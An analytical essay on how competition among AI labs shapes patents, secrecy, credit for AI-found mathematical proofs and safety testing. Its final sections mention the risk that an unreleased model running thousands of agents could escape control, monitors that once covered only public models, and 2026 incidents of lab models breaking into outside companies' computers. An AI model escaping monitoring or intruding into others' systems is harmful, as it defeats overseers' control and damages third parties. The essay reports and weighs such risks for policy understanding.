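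A patent goes to the first inventor to file an application. A team that files a week too late can lose the right to use its own invention, even if it developed it independently. Some scholars worry that this rule makes inventors race to the patent office and do less to refine their inventions, as Ouellette (2021) notes in *How Do Innovation Races Affect Research Quality?*, a review for Jotwell.

A trade secret gives weaker protection than a patent because its owner can sue someone who steals it, but not a rival who discovers the same thing independently. The secret is therefore valuable only until rivals catch up.

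Suppose a lab has finished a model that uses a new method. If it launches now, there is a 5% chance of a failure that destroys the whole value of its lead. Testing for two months first would remove that risk. The table shows how many months of exclusive sales the lab can expect in each case, given that a patent lasts 20 years from filing.

| How the lab protects the method | Launch now | Test for two months first |
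|---|---|---|
| Patent, filed before the tests | 228 months | 238 months |
| Secret that rivals will discover in a year whatever the lab does | 11.4 months | 10 months |
| Secret that rivals can learn only from the product, a year after launch | 11.4 months | 12 months |

A lab with a patent is better off running the tests before launch. It can file before testing begins, so filing quickly doesn't have to mean launching quickly. If the lab relies on secrecy instead and rivals are about to discover the method anyway, testing uses up more of its lead than it protects, so the lab is better off skipping the tests. If rivals can learn the method only from the product, waiting to launch doesn't shorten the lead, so the tests are worthwhile.

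A patent gives a lab a reason to delay its launch only if the method will stay useful for long enough. In this example, a lab with a patent does better by launching now if its method will be obsolete in less than 40 months.

### What the labs patent

IFI Claims' *Inventing AI* (2026) counted the AI patent applications that companies filed in 2025.

| Company | United States | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
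| Samsung | 682 | 2,162 |
| Google | 671 | 1,672 |
| OpenAI | 27 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 8 |
| xAI | None found | None found |
| DeepSeek | None found | None found |

The counts may miss some applications, because patent offices usually keep them secret for about 18 months, but the companies that file the most patents are not the ones with the best models. Samsung is first in the table, while Anthropic, which makes some of the strongest models, filed eight applications. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, has said that "patents are for the weak". An IFI manager told Axios that some AI companies rely more heavily on trade secrets (*Patents for AI agents accelerate*, 2026).

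Unlike the other leading labs, Google patents heavily. Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026) ranks its parent company, Alphabet, first among American owners of generative AI patents, with 1,083 patent families (groups of filings for the same invention). But large, long-established technology companies like Google tend to patent heavily whether or not they are in a race.

OpenAI's patents mostly cover product features that users can see, such as how ChatGPT edits a document. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) found that the company owned 69 patent families in July 2026. OpenAI had filed 49 of them itself, none before mid-2022, and acquired the other 20 by buying two smaller companies. PatentVest reports that none of the 69 covers a model's architecture, its training recipe or the methods that make it behave well. That claim is probably too strong, since PatentVest's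 own list includes a group of filings on training, scaling and safety.

OpenAI's filing dates suggest that its launches determined when it applied for patents, and that the wish for a patent did little to bring those launches forward. OpenAI applied for a patent on Canvas, a writing tool, three days before launching it. Four of its patents on video generation date from 14 February 2024, the day before it announced its video model Sora. A company racing for patents would file as soon as it could describe an invention. OpenAI seems to have waited until a launch was about to make the invention public, because in many countries an invention can't be patented after it is made public. One exception is a method for training models to operate a computer, for which OpenAI filed in April 2023, about two years before labs began competing over such products.

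OpenAI has sometimes tried to get patents quickly. The IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) noted that the patent office had granted some of OpenAI's first nine patents within nine or ten months, and that OpenAI appeared to have chosen a fast and costly route. It suggested that OpenAI wanted patents to enforce or to use in negotiations. This hurry begins only once an invention is ready to file, so it gives researchers no reason to work faster.

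OpenAI also published some of its most influential ideas without patenting them, including its work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Once a method is public, nobody else can patent it. A lab that only wants to be free to use its own method can therefore publish it and stay out of any patent race.

### Have labs enforced patents against each other?

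No frontier lab is publicly known to have sued another over the core methods behind its models, although one would expect such lawsuits if patents were driving the race. Google's patent on the transformer would be an obvious basis for one, because most of its rivals' language models use that design, but Google is not reported to have sued any of them over it. Labs may have made threats or agreed licences in private.

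The public patent suits come from outside the frontier labs. Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued OpenAI over five patents (Quinn, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation*). A Texas company has sued Anthropic over patents on attention, the technique a model uses to weigh different parts of a text (Law360, *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents*). The Massachusetts Institute of Technology sued Microsoft twice and Amazon once between May and early December 2026. *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?* (Robert, 2026) reports that lawyers expect many more suits over AI and data centres. Such suits make AI development more expensive, but they give labs little reason to race each other.

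One reason labs don't sue may be that it is hard to prove what a rival does inside its own data centres. A lab that sued could also expect a countersuit. OpenAI pledged in *Our approach to patents* (2025), first published in October 2024, to use its patents only defensively. The pledge doesn't protect anyone who threatens or sues OpenAI, helps others to do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users".

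MBHB's *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024), a law firm's commentary, argued that these exceptions are so broad that the pledge promises little. For instance, a competitor that took OpenAI's customers might arguably be harming it. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor, said in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge* that it was unclear whether the pledge had any legal force, and that OpenAI could still sue over copyright, trade secrets or breach of contract.

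Some of OpenAI's rivals have made a firmer commitment. In April 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the drug company Genentech launched the Shared AI License Foundation (2026). Scherer (2026) reports in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* that members pay $25,000 a year and may use one another's patents on building and training foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. The agreement doesn't cover hardware, user interfaces or specialised applications. OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI had not joined at that point.

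The agreement is a particularly good deal for Anthropic, which supplies 0.3% of the patents it covers, while IBM supplies about 60%. But Microsoft and Meta have also given up the power to keep Anthropic from using their core methods, which suggests they aren't racing to gain that power. The foundation's stated aim is to speed up AI development by reducing legal disputes. If its members are right that fewer disputes would do this, patents currently slow the labs down, and weakening them further would speed up the race.

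### How labs keep their methods secret

Patents have mattered little, while labs have become more secretive. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training method from its March 2023 technical report, citing both competition and safety. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

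One DeepMind researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), could not imagine the lab now releasing the papers that introduced the transformer. The lab's six-month embargo on papers also gives a rough idea of how long a secret stays valuable. A patent would have lasted 20 years, but DeepMind apparently thought a six-month head start justified the embargo, even though it frustrated its own researchers.

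Employees can also take secrets with them when they leave. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements not to join a competitor, so a lab that loses staff has to show that someone took specific secrets. xAI tried this when it sued OpenAI in September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026. She found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself.

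xAI amended its complaint and lost again on 15 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), Lin held that asking a new employee to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft. The Next Web (2026) adds that xAI cannot bring the same claims again. In July, OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1 million of its legal fees. If other judges take the same view, labs will find it hard to stop know-how from spreading as people change jobs.

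Apple also sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that former Apple employees had taken trade secrets. OpenAI countersued on 27 November with a similar accusation (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets*, 2026). Both companies deny wrongdoing, and the court has not ruled. The dispute is about consumer devices, so it is weak evidence about the race to build better models.

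A rival can also learn from a model without hiring anyone, by distilling it. This means training a new model on the existing one's answers, which cheaply gives the new model some of the same abilities. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three labs had begun sharing information to detect Chinese competitors distilling their models in breach of their terms of service. They did so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. So rivals can cooperate when copying threatens all of them.

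Distillation can begin only when outsiders can query a model, so it resembles the last row of the earlier example. A lab that feared only distillation would have some reason to delay a launch or restrict access. The threat of independent discovery is a reason not to delay, because competitors' research continues while the lab waits. Labs face both threats, and which matters more probably varies by method.

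### Does faster copying increase the hurry?

If methods spread quickly, a 20-year patent loses much of its value and a lab has to keep finding new advantages. But the earlier example suggests that faster copying doesn't always make labs hurry more.

Suppose again that rivals will discover the secret on a date the lab can't change. If that date is a year away, skipping the tests gains the lab 1.4 months of exclusive sales on average. If it is three months away, the gain rises to about 1.9 months, because the tests would use up most of the lead. But if rivals will catch up in a week, skipping the tests gains less than a week of sales, and even a mild fear of embarrassment might make the lab run them. The temptation is strongest when rivals would catch up just as the tests ended.

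Faster copying also makes each advance worth less. A three-month lead brings in about a quarter as much as a year's lead, so the lab has less reason to pay for the research. This fits Gan's finding that labs would stop racing if they all published their results immediately. Frontier labs' methods seem to spread too fast for patents to be worth much but slowly enough for a head start to be valuable. A lead measured in months is about as long as a serious round of safety tests might take.

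If customers tend to stay with whichever lab they try first, a brief lead can bring in money long after rivals have caught up. This lock-in would give a lab a strong reason to launch early even if its method stayed secret for only a few weeks.

### Getting credit while keeping the method secret

A lab that hides a method can't get credit for inventing it. Someone else may find the same thing later, publish it and become known as the discoverer, as happened with Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, after the lab published how it worked. The company might now keep a comparable advance in language models secret, at least for a while.

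A lab that restricts publication can lose researchers who want recognition. Nolan reports that DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% three years later. Analysts at Zeki Data, which compiled the figures, think DeepMind's publication rules may have contributed. But competitors were also offering very high pay and valuable shares, and a quarter of those who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, which also keeps many of its methods private. The wish to publish therefore probably doesn't explain most of the departures.

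Labs can still get credit for what their models do. Anyone can see a high score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, without learning how the lab trained the model. The same is true of a mathematical proof, such as the one OpenAI produced with an internal model. Labs can also choose which results to show. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that DeepMind held back work in which Google's models performed poorly, as well as research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

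Credit for a benchmark score may make labs hurry more than credit for a method. The inventor of a method keeps priority permanently, but a record score lasts only until another lab beats it, perhaps within weeks. Researchers can also publish a method without releasing a product, whereas a lab usually announces a score when it launches a model. By keeping methods unpublished, secrecy could therefore shift competition for credit from papers to launches, where haste is more likely to put the public at risk. High scores also attract customers, so it is hard to tell how much of the hurry comes from competition for credit.

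## What happened when AI labs competed to solve famous mathematics problems?

Famous mathematics problems are the clearest available case of labs competing for credit, because the solutions have little direct commercial value. Customers don't need to know whether an idealised fluid can reach infinite speed, for example. A proof may still impress investors and people choosing a chatbot, but credit is probably a larger part of the reward than in a product launch.

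### Disputes over timing and novelty in 2025

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a model that scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. OpenAI got the first headlines by announcing its score on 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony, after former medallists had graded the answers. DeepMind waited until 21 July, when the Olympiad's own graders had confirmed its score. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said the organisers had asked labs to hold back so that the students could enjoy their success first. OpenAI said an organiser had asked it only to wait until the ceremony was over, and that it had done so.

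That October, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Weil deleted the post. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but Weil could have avoided the embarrassment by emailing Bloom before he posted.

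### The idea behind the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes prize problem is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. The official statement has four versions. Versions A and B require a proof that blowup never happens, while C and D require an example of blowup, in which a smooth outside force may push on the fluid.

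Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, developed the approach that led to the solution. Most researchers were using computer simulations to look for blowup, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral thesis, which Córdoba supervised, introduced a method that needed no computer. It combines an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a new solution that blows up.

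By 2023, the pair had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. But combining the layers made the outside force rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The remaining step was to make the force smooth, and two groups using AI did so in the summer of 2026, one for Euler and the other for Navier–Stokes.

A strict priority rule would give Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa little credit because others finished first, but their colleagues have given them more. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine, "It would have been nice to do this ourselves."

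### From a rumour to a proof

Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent about a year trying to extend the two men's work. Buckmaster describes this as a personal collaboration in which neither employer was officially involved. They used several companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex.

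| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force | |
| 22 August | Verify the proof in Lean | |
| 28 August | | Starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears that someone has solved two Millennium Prize problems, and sets its agents to work |
| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours | The mathematician replies that details would help them avoid competing |
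| 5 September | | The agents find a Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks to OpenAI twice | Finishes checking the proof in Lean and contacts the pair |
| 7 September | Publish three results just before midnight | |
| 8 September | | Publishes its proof about 12 hours later |

The rumour was wrong. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem with a smooth force, which is not a Millennium Prize problem. They also believed they had proved blowup for an easier problem related to Navier–Stokes.

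OpenAI tried its new model on every open Millennium problem and a few other problems. According to OpenAI, it divided its agents into groups and gave them different versions of each problem. Nearly 100 agents first solved the version of the Euler problem with no outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Partway through, it switched the agents to a later version of the model, which was still in training.

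The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had already released, took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean.

The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the text the agents produced for all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. A little over 40% of that text, costing about $6.5 million, was for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's real costs were probably different, but it seems to have spent several times the value of the prize.

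### What the two sides dispute

Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had learned from his work which direction to take. According to Scientific American's account of his allegations, OpenAI already had a team on the problem but turned to the versions with an outside force after hearing about the pair's progress. Buckmaster said that he knew of almost nobody else taking that route, and that a model wouldn't arrive at it in a few days from the problem statement alone.

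Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who dealt with the pair, denied this and said OpenAI had not used their prompts or proofs. It adds that OpenAI's Euler proof used a totally different method from theirs, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one.

The similarity is weaker evidence of copying than it may seem. Versions C and D allow a force, so anyone trying to construct a blowup has an obvious reason to consider one. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had also published their method, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Two teams that start from the same papers may well produce similar proofs.

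An indirect influence through user data is harder to rule out. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before it was public, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Mills reports that OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, and that people with personal accounts can opt out. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, the matter depends on which products and plans the pair used, and on whether OpenAI releases its agents' logs.

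The two sides also disagree about authorship. Buckmaster says OpenAI made him two offers on 6 September. Under one, the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes proof the next day. Under the other, Buckmaster alone would write a paper presenting the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found it. He declined both. He also says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author.

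Bubeck says he never asked to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work. By his account, he said it would be simpler if Alpöge didn't work for Anthropic, because an Anthropic employee shouldn't be an author of OpenAI's proof. He also says the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models, so he couldn't treat Alpöge as an independent academic.

In both versions, OpenAI was willing to make Buckmaster an author of the Navier–Stokes paper but not Alpöge. The remaining dispute is whether Bubeck wanted Alpöge's name off anything else.

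Buckmaster said he would go public if OpenAI released its result as proposed. Bubeck asked why Buckmaster would ruin his career, which Buckmaster took as a threat. Bubeck has apologised for what he called an "extremely poor choice of words". He says that he took the remark back at once, that the call had already turned hostile, and that he was reacting to unfounded accusations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended Bubeck's conduct. TNW notes that no independent investigator has examined either account.

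### Did the rumour make anyone hurry?

The rumour clearly affected when OpenAI started. Both the company and Altman say so, and labs rarely admit so openly that they acted because of a rival. But OpenAI also cites the sudden improvement in its model. The company would probably have tried that model on famous problems soon anyway, so the rumour may have brought the attempt forward by only a few weeks, or even days.

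OpenAI was less clearly racing for priority, because it believed that someone else had already solved the problem. In the patent-race models, a firm drops out when it learns that its rival has won, because there is nothing left to win, but OpenAI started at that point. Altman wrote that the company was "curious if ours could do it too", which suggests that it wanted to show it could match Anthropic. A lab can want this kind of prestige without caring who was first.

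OpenAI's first message to Alpöge supports this reading. Bubeck wrote that recognising the pair's priority mattered most to OpenAI and that they should have all the academic accolades. But OpenAI may have given up little by offering this, because everyone would still have learned that its model could solve a Millennium problem, which is the part of the credit most likely to help a company. Once OpenAI found out that the pair had solved only Euler, it recognised their priority for that result and claimed Navier–Stokes for itself.

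The argument over Alpöge's name also looks like a contest between companies. OpenAI offered lead authorship to a university professor but was reluctant to share it with an employee of its closest competitor. OpenAI also had a practical reason, because working on the proof would have given that employee access to its internal technology. Still, the episode suggests that a lab may care more about which company benefits from the credit than about which mathematician gets it.

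Buckmaster and Alpöge are a simpler example of scientists who feared being scooped. They had a verified Euler proof on 22 August and had planned to spend weeks making it readable. They then heard that news of their work had reached OpenAI, and published on 7 September. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists stop improving a paper sooner when a rival is more likely and closer behind. Within a few days, the pair had gone from facing almost no competition to facing possible competition from one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world.

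Better information might have prevented some of the rush. OpenAI was chasing a result that didn't exist, much as structural biologists hurry to beat rivals who never appear. When Buckmaster wrote to OpenAI on 3 September, he said that he and Alpöge would soon post work, but he didn't say which problem they had solved. OpenAI's agents had been running for two days by then. Each side had reason not to name the problem, since doing so would have shown a competitor where to look.

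### What the hurry cost

The most visible harm was a badly written paper. Buckmaster said the Euler write-up could "only be described as AI slop", apologised for it, and blamed outside pressure. He had called the first AI-generated version of the proof the most horrendous he had ever read. A proof like this establishes that a statement is true, but other mathematicians must do a lot of work to learn anything from it.

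The pair still cared about correctness, and held back their result on the easier relative of Navier–Stokes because they hadn't finished checking it by computer in Lean. They sacrificed the aspects of quality that only a patient reader would notice. If AI labs behave similarly, hurry would do the most damage to safety work that has no clear test of success, such as looking for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

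Lean doesn't remove every risk of error either. As Quanta Magazine explains, people still have to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the one mathematicians meant to prove.

The desire for credit can also encourage care. In August 2026, a month before the Navier–Stokes dispute, Anthropic published a result that Claude had found about the zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. The mathematician James Maynard praised the company for avoiding hype and giving due credit to earlier work, according to Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*. A lab that wants mathematicians' respect has some reason to behave this way, though building a reputation for restraint takes longer than getting press coverage.

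### How mathematicians responded

Before the Navier–Stokes proof, mathematicians had already objected to hurried announcements. On 2 June 2026, Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which grew out of a conference the previous September. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. The declaration criticised companies for announcing results in press releases and blog posts, often with no research paper, to get publicity on "market timelines" before other mathematicians could evaluate the results. It argued that this exaggerates what the tools did and undervalues the people whose work made the result possible.

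The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose which tools they used and to look actively for earlier work that deserves credit. It also asks that results continue to appear in peer-reviewed publications and that only people, not AI systems, receive credit and bear responsibility. It acknowledges that following these principles may sometimes delay a result. Mathematicians have no formal say in companies' decisions, so the declaration can only appeal to the labs and to the mathematicians who work with them.

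On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics, issued a sharper statement. Tao (2026) published it on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists argued that solving a problem is a means to understanding, and that companies have turned it into a benchmark. A famous problem used to guide people towards new ideas because nobody could solve it without them. The medallists warned that if machines produce answers faster than people can absorb them, this could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

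The medallists complained that companies had announced some solutions without leaving time to write them up properly, identify the new ideas or cite earlier work, according to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. The medallists said this haste had led to serious problems of attribution and plagiarism. Tao regretted that they hadn't consulted as widely as the Leiden group, but said the situation was too urgent to wait.

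Tao's signature was notable because he had long been optimistic about AI in mathematics and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao now thought the situation had become much worse and that companies were increasingly focused on racing to build powerful AI, whatever its value to society. More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September.

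In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics was in crisis but not that understanding is everyone's primary goal. He wrote that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand things, while others, including him, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps. He didn't want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong. He also disclosed that OpenAI had given him free early access to its models, though it had never paid him.

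Gowers's objection matters for credit because, if many mathematicians sincerely value solutions for their own sake, a lab that solves a famous problem gives them something they want. The esteem it receives then isn't just a result of marketing.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) presents two other critics. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding matters most but pointed out that universities and journals have rewarded people for output for decades. He thought it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for doing well in it. He wanted the medallists to propose changes to how mathematicians reward one another.

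Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argued that if AI can solve famous problems easily, they were less difficult than people thought, and that learning this is itself a discovery. He acknowledged that AI disrupts a system that gives prestige to the first person to solve a hard problem. If he is right, the contest could fade on its own, because a lab will gain less esteem from a proof once several labs can produce one at will. But labs might move on to another field where success still impresses people.

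OpenAI has also been receiving outside advice on how to coordinate the release of further results from an internal model. The advice comes from a group of mathematicians and physicists, including Gowers, that formed in September to advise AI companies on mathematical research. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group.

### Who got credit for the Riemann hypothesis?

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he had proved it with Claude, along with a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis. He published the proof only in Lean, as about 17 million lines of code.

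Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he had checked the whole proof by the next day and found no errors. His check included a second program, written independently of Lean's own checker. Explaining why the hypothesis is true took longer. On 22 November, he posted a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI models, that still did not fully explain thirteen of the necessary steps.

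Most accounts credit both Alpöge and the model. Rubinstein calls it the "Alpöge/Claude proof", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts Claude first. Alpöge wrote that he had discovered the proof while working with Claude, but that Claude had far outpaced him near the end. Sharing credit with Claude goes against the Leiden principle that AI systems should receive none. OpenAI's announcement in September, by contrast, attributed the Navier–Stokes proof to an internal system and named none of the company's researchers. Anthropic benefits whether the credit goes to Alpöge or Claude, because headlines described Alpöge as an Anthropic mathematician.

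Alpöge thanked a long list of colleagues and praised OpenAI's mathematical taste. His timeline of the discovery begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result that used a related technique. The proof was complete by 16 November, so the announcement may have helped an employee of OpenAI's main rival solve a more famous problem within six weeks. Merton would have recognised this as the benefit of sharing results to get credit, but it also shows how openness can speed up a competitor.

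Alpöge announced the proof four days after it was finished. He acknowledged that he hadn't yet mastered much of the mathematics around it, and he regretted the timing. He had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it, and he had to respect a constraint. He said that he alone was responsible for feeling unable to wait. If so, his own eagerness helped set the date, along with whatever the company wanted. The announcement brought no obvious financial reward that day. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic mathematician claims to prove Riemann hypothesis*, noted that Anthropic's shares fell by about 12%, though share prices move for many reasons.

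Another mathematician seems to have felt the pressure too. Alessandro Maria Masullo was working on a different possible proof, and a mathematics blog published what it called a "hurried announcement" of his work on the same day as Alpöge's. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself described his 940-page manuscript as far from ready. Anyone who wants to show they reached a result independently has to say so quickly, before people assume they borrowed from the winner.

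The prize money can't explain why the labs rushed over a matter of days, because the Clay Mathematics Institute won't consider an award until a solution has been published and has stood for at least two years. But news coverage and colleagues' admiration arrive within hours.

### Did the contest put anyone in danger?

The contest harmed people's standing and their trust in one another, though a badly written proof doesn't injure anyone. Researchers now have reason to wonder whether a company whose tools they use might compete with them. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could have lost much of the recognition they deserved if others hadn't spoken up for them.

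The greater risk came from the system that produced the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI ran thousands of agents on a model more capable than anything it had released, which it had begun training four days earlier. An unreleased model can still cause harm if it escapes control or gets into outside computers. OpenAI says it used the same monitoring and isolation as in all its frontier model evaluations. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, added that the model ran on computers with heightened security and no live access to the web.

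If these statements are accurate, the hurry didn't make OpenAI less careful than usual, but they don't establish that its usual care was sufficient. According to TNW, Brown also said that OpenAI's monitors had at one time covered only models in public use, not models under evaluation. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether it had tested the new model for dangerous behaviour before starting the agents. With no reported accident and no outside inspection, the case by itself doesn't show that competition for credit endangered anyone.

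Some people see the danger in what the proofs reveal about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, said people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more often than any other mathematical result. Mowshowitz quotes his argument that the methods behind the proof should work for any task whose results a computer can test, including making AI better. If so, a contest over theorems might speed up much more dangerous work.

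That is possible, but only if labs trained stronger models, or trained them sooner, to win at mathematics. OpenAI began training its model on 28 August, before it heard the rumour. The rumour changed how the company used the model, but there is no sign that it changed the decision to build the model.

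## Have frontier labs cut safety work to stay ahead?

Competition has probably led at least one frontier lab to test its models less, and it is one reason another withdrew a promise to pause. In 2026, several labs' models broke into outside companies' computers, which shows that a lab's carelessness can harm other people. But the known causes of those break-ins look more like mistakes than like tests skipped to stay ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed some of their work even though this set them back considerably, which we wouldn't expect if racing alone explained their behavior.

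### Shorter tests before release

In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described concerns that lab employees had shared for a report to the US government. These concerns don't show that any lab cut a test, but two later reports about OpenAI give some idea of how long its tests took.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to launch before the conference and had given safety staff nine days to test the model. If the report is right, this is the clearest known case of competition reducing safety work, because a rival's event set the deadline. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

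The Financial Times reported on 11 April 2025 that OpenAI had recently allowed only days for safety tests of new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. The newspaper's eight sources also said the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester who thought the company should have been getting more cautious, and links the change to competition from Google, Meta and xAI.

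OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its tests faster. That is plausible, and GPT-4 sets a high standard for comparison because OpenAI had few strong competitors when it tested that model. But automation wouldn't explain why people who knew the work thought it had become less thorough. Competition was probably one cause, along with a belief inside the company that the new models weren't dangerous enough to need longer tests. Nobody is known to have traced an accident to the shorter tests, so they are evidence that speed lowers care but not that it endangers others.

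Labs have also published safety reports late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and took about six weeks to publish a report. When a report is late, people are already using the model before outsiders can read about gaps in the tests and object to them. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor, though, and Google had called its release experimental.

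Launch dates are harder to interpret. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said it would soon release its model Astra, and Anthropic released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to go public. Labs also release models so often now that some announcements will coincide by chance. OpenAI limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. Its *Path to Astra* explains that the model could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

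### Safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all reserved some freedom to do less about safety if their competitors do less. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which the company was rewriting in August 2026, allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

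There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If criminals can already get a dangerous ability from one lab's model, a second lab that withholds the same ability protects hardly anyone and may lose customers. OpenAI's last condition should also prevent a downward spiral, because if every lab kept to it, none could be the first to fall below the others. The clause is more worrying if some labs lack this condition, or if a lab misjudges its rivals, which could easily happen because a lab can try a competitor's product but usually can't inspect all its safeguards.

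Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its promise to halt development if dangerous abilities appeared before the right protections were in place. It cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor quotes an executive who saw little sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In August 2025, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had listed such a promise as a typical feature of safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

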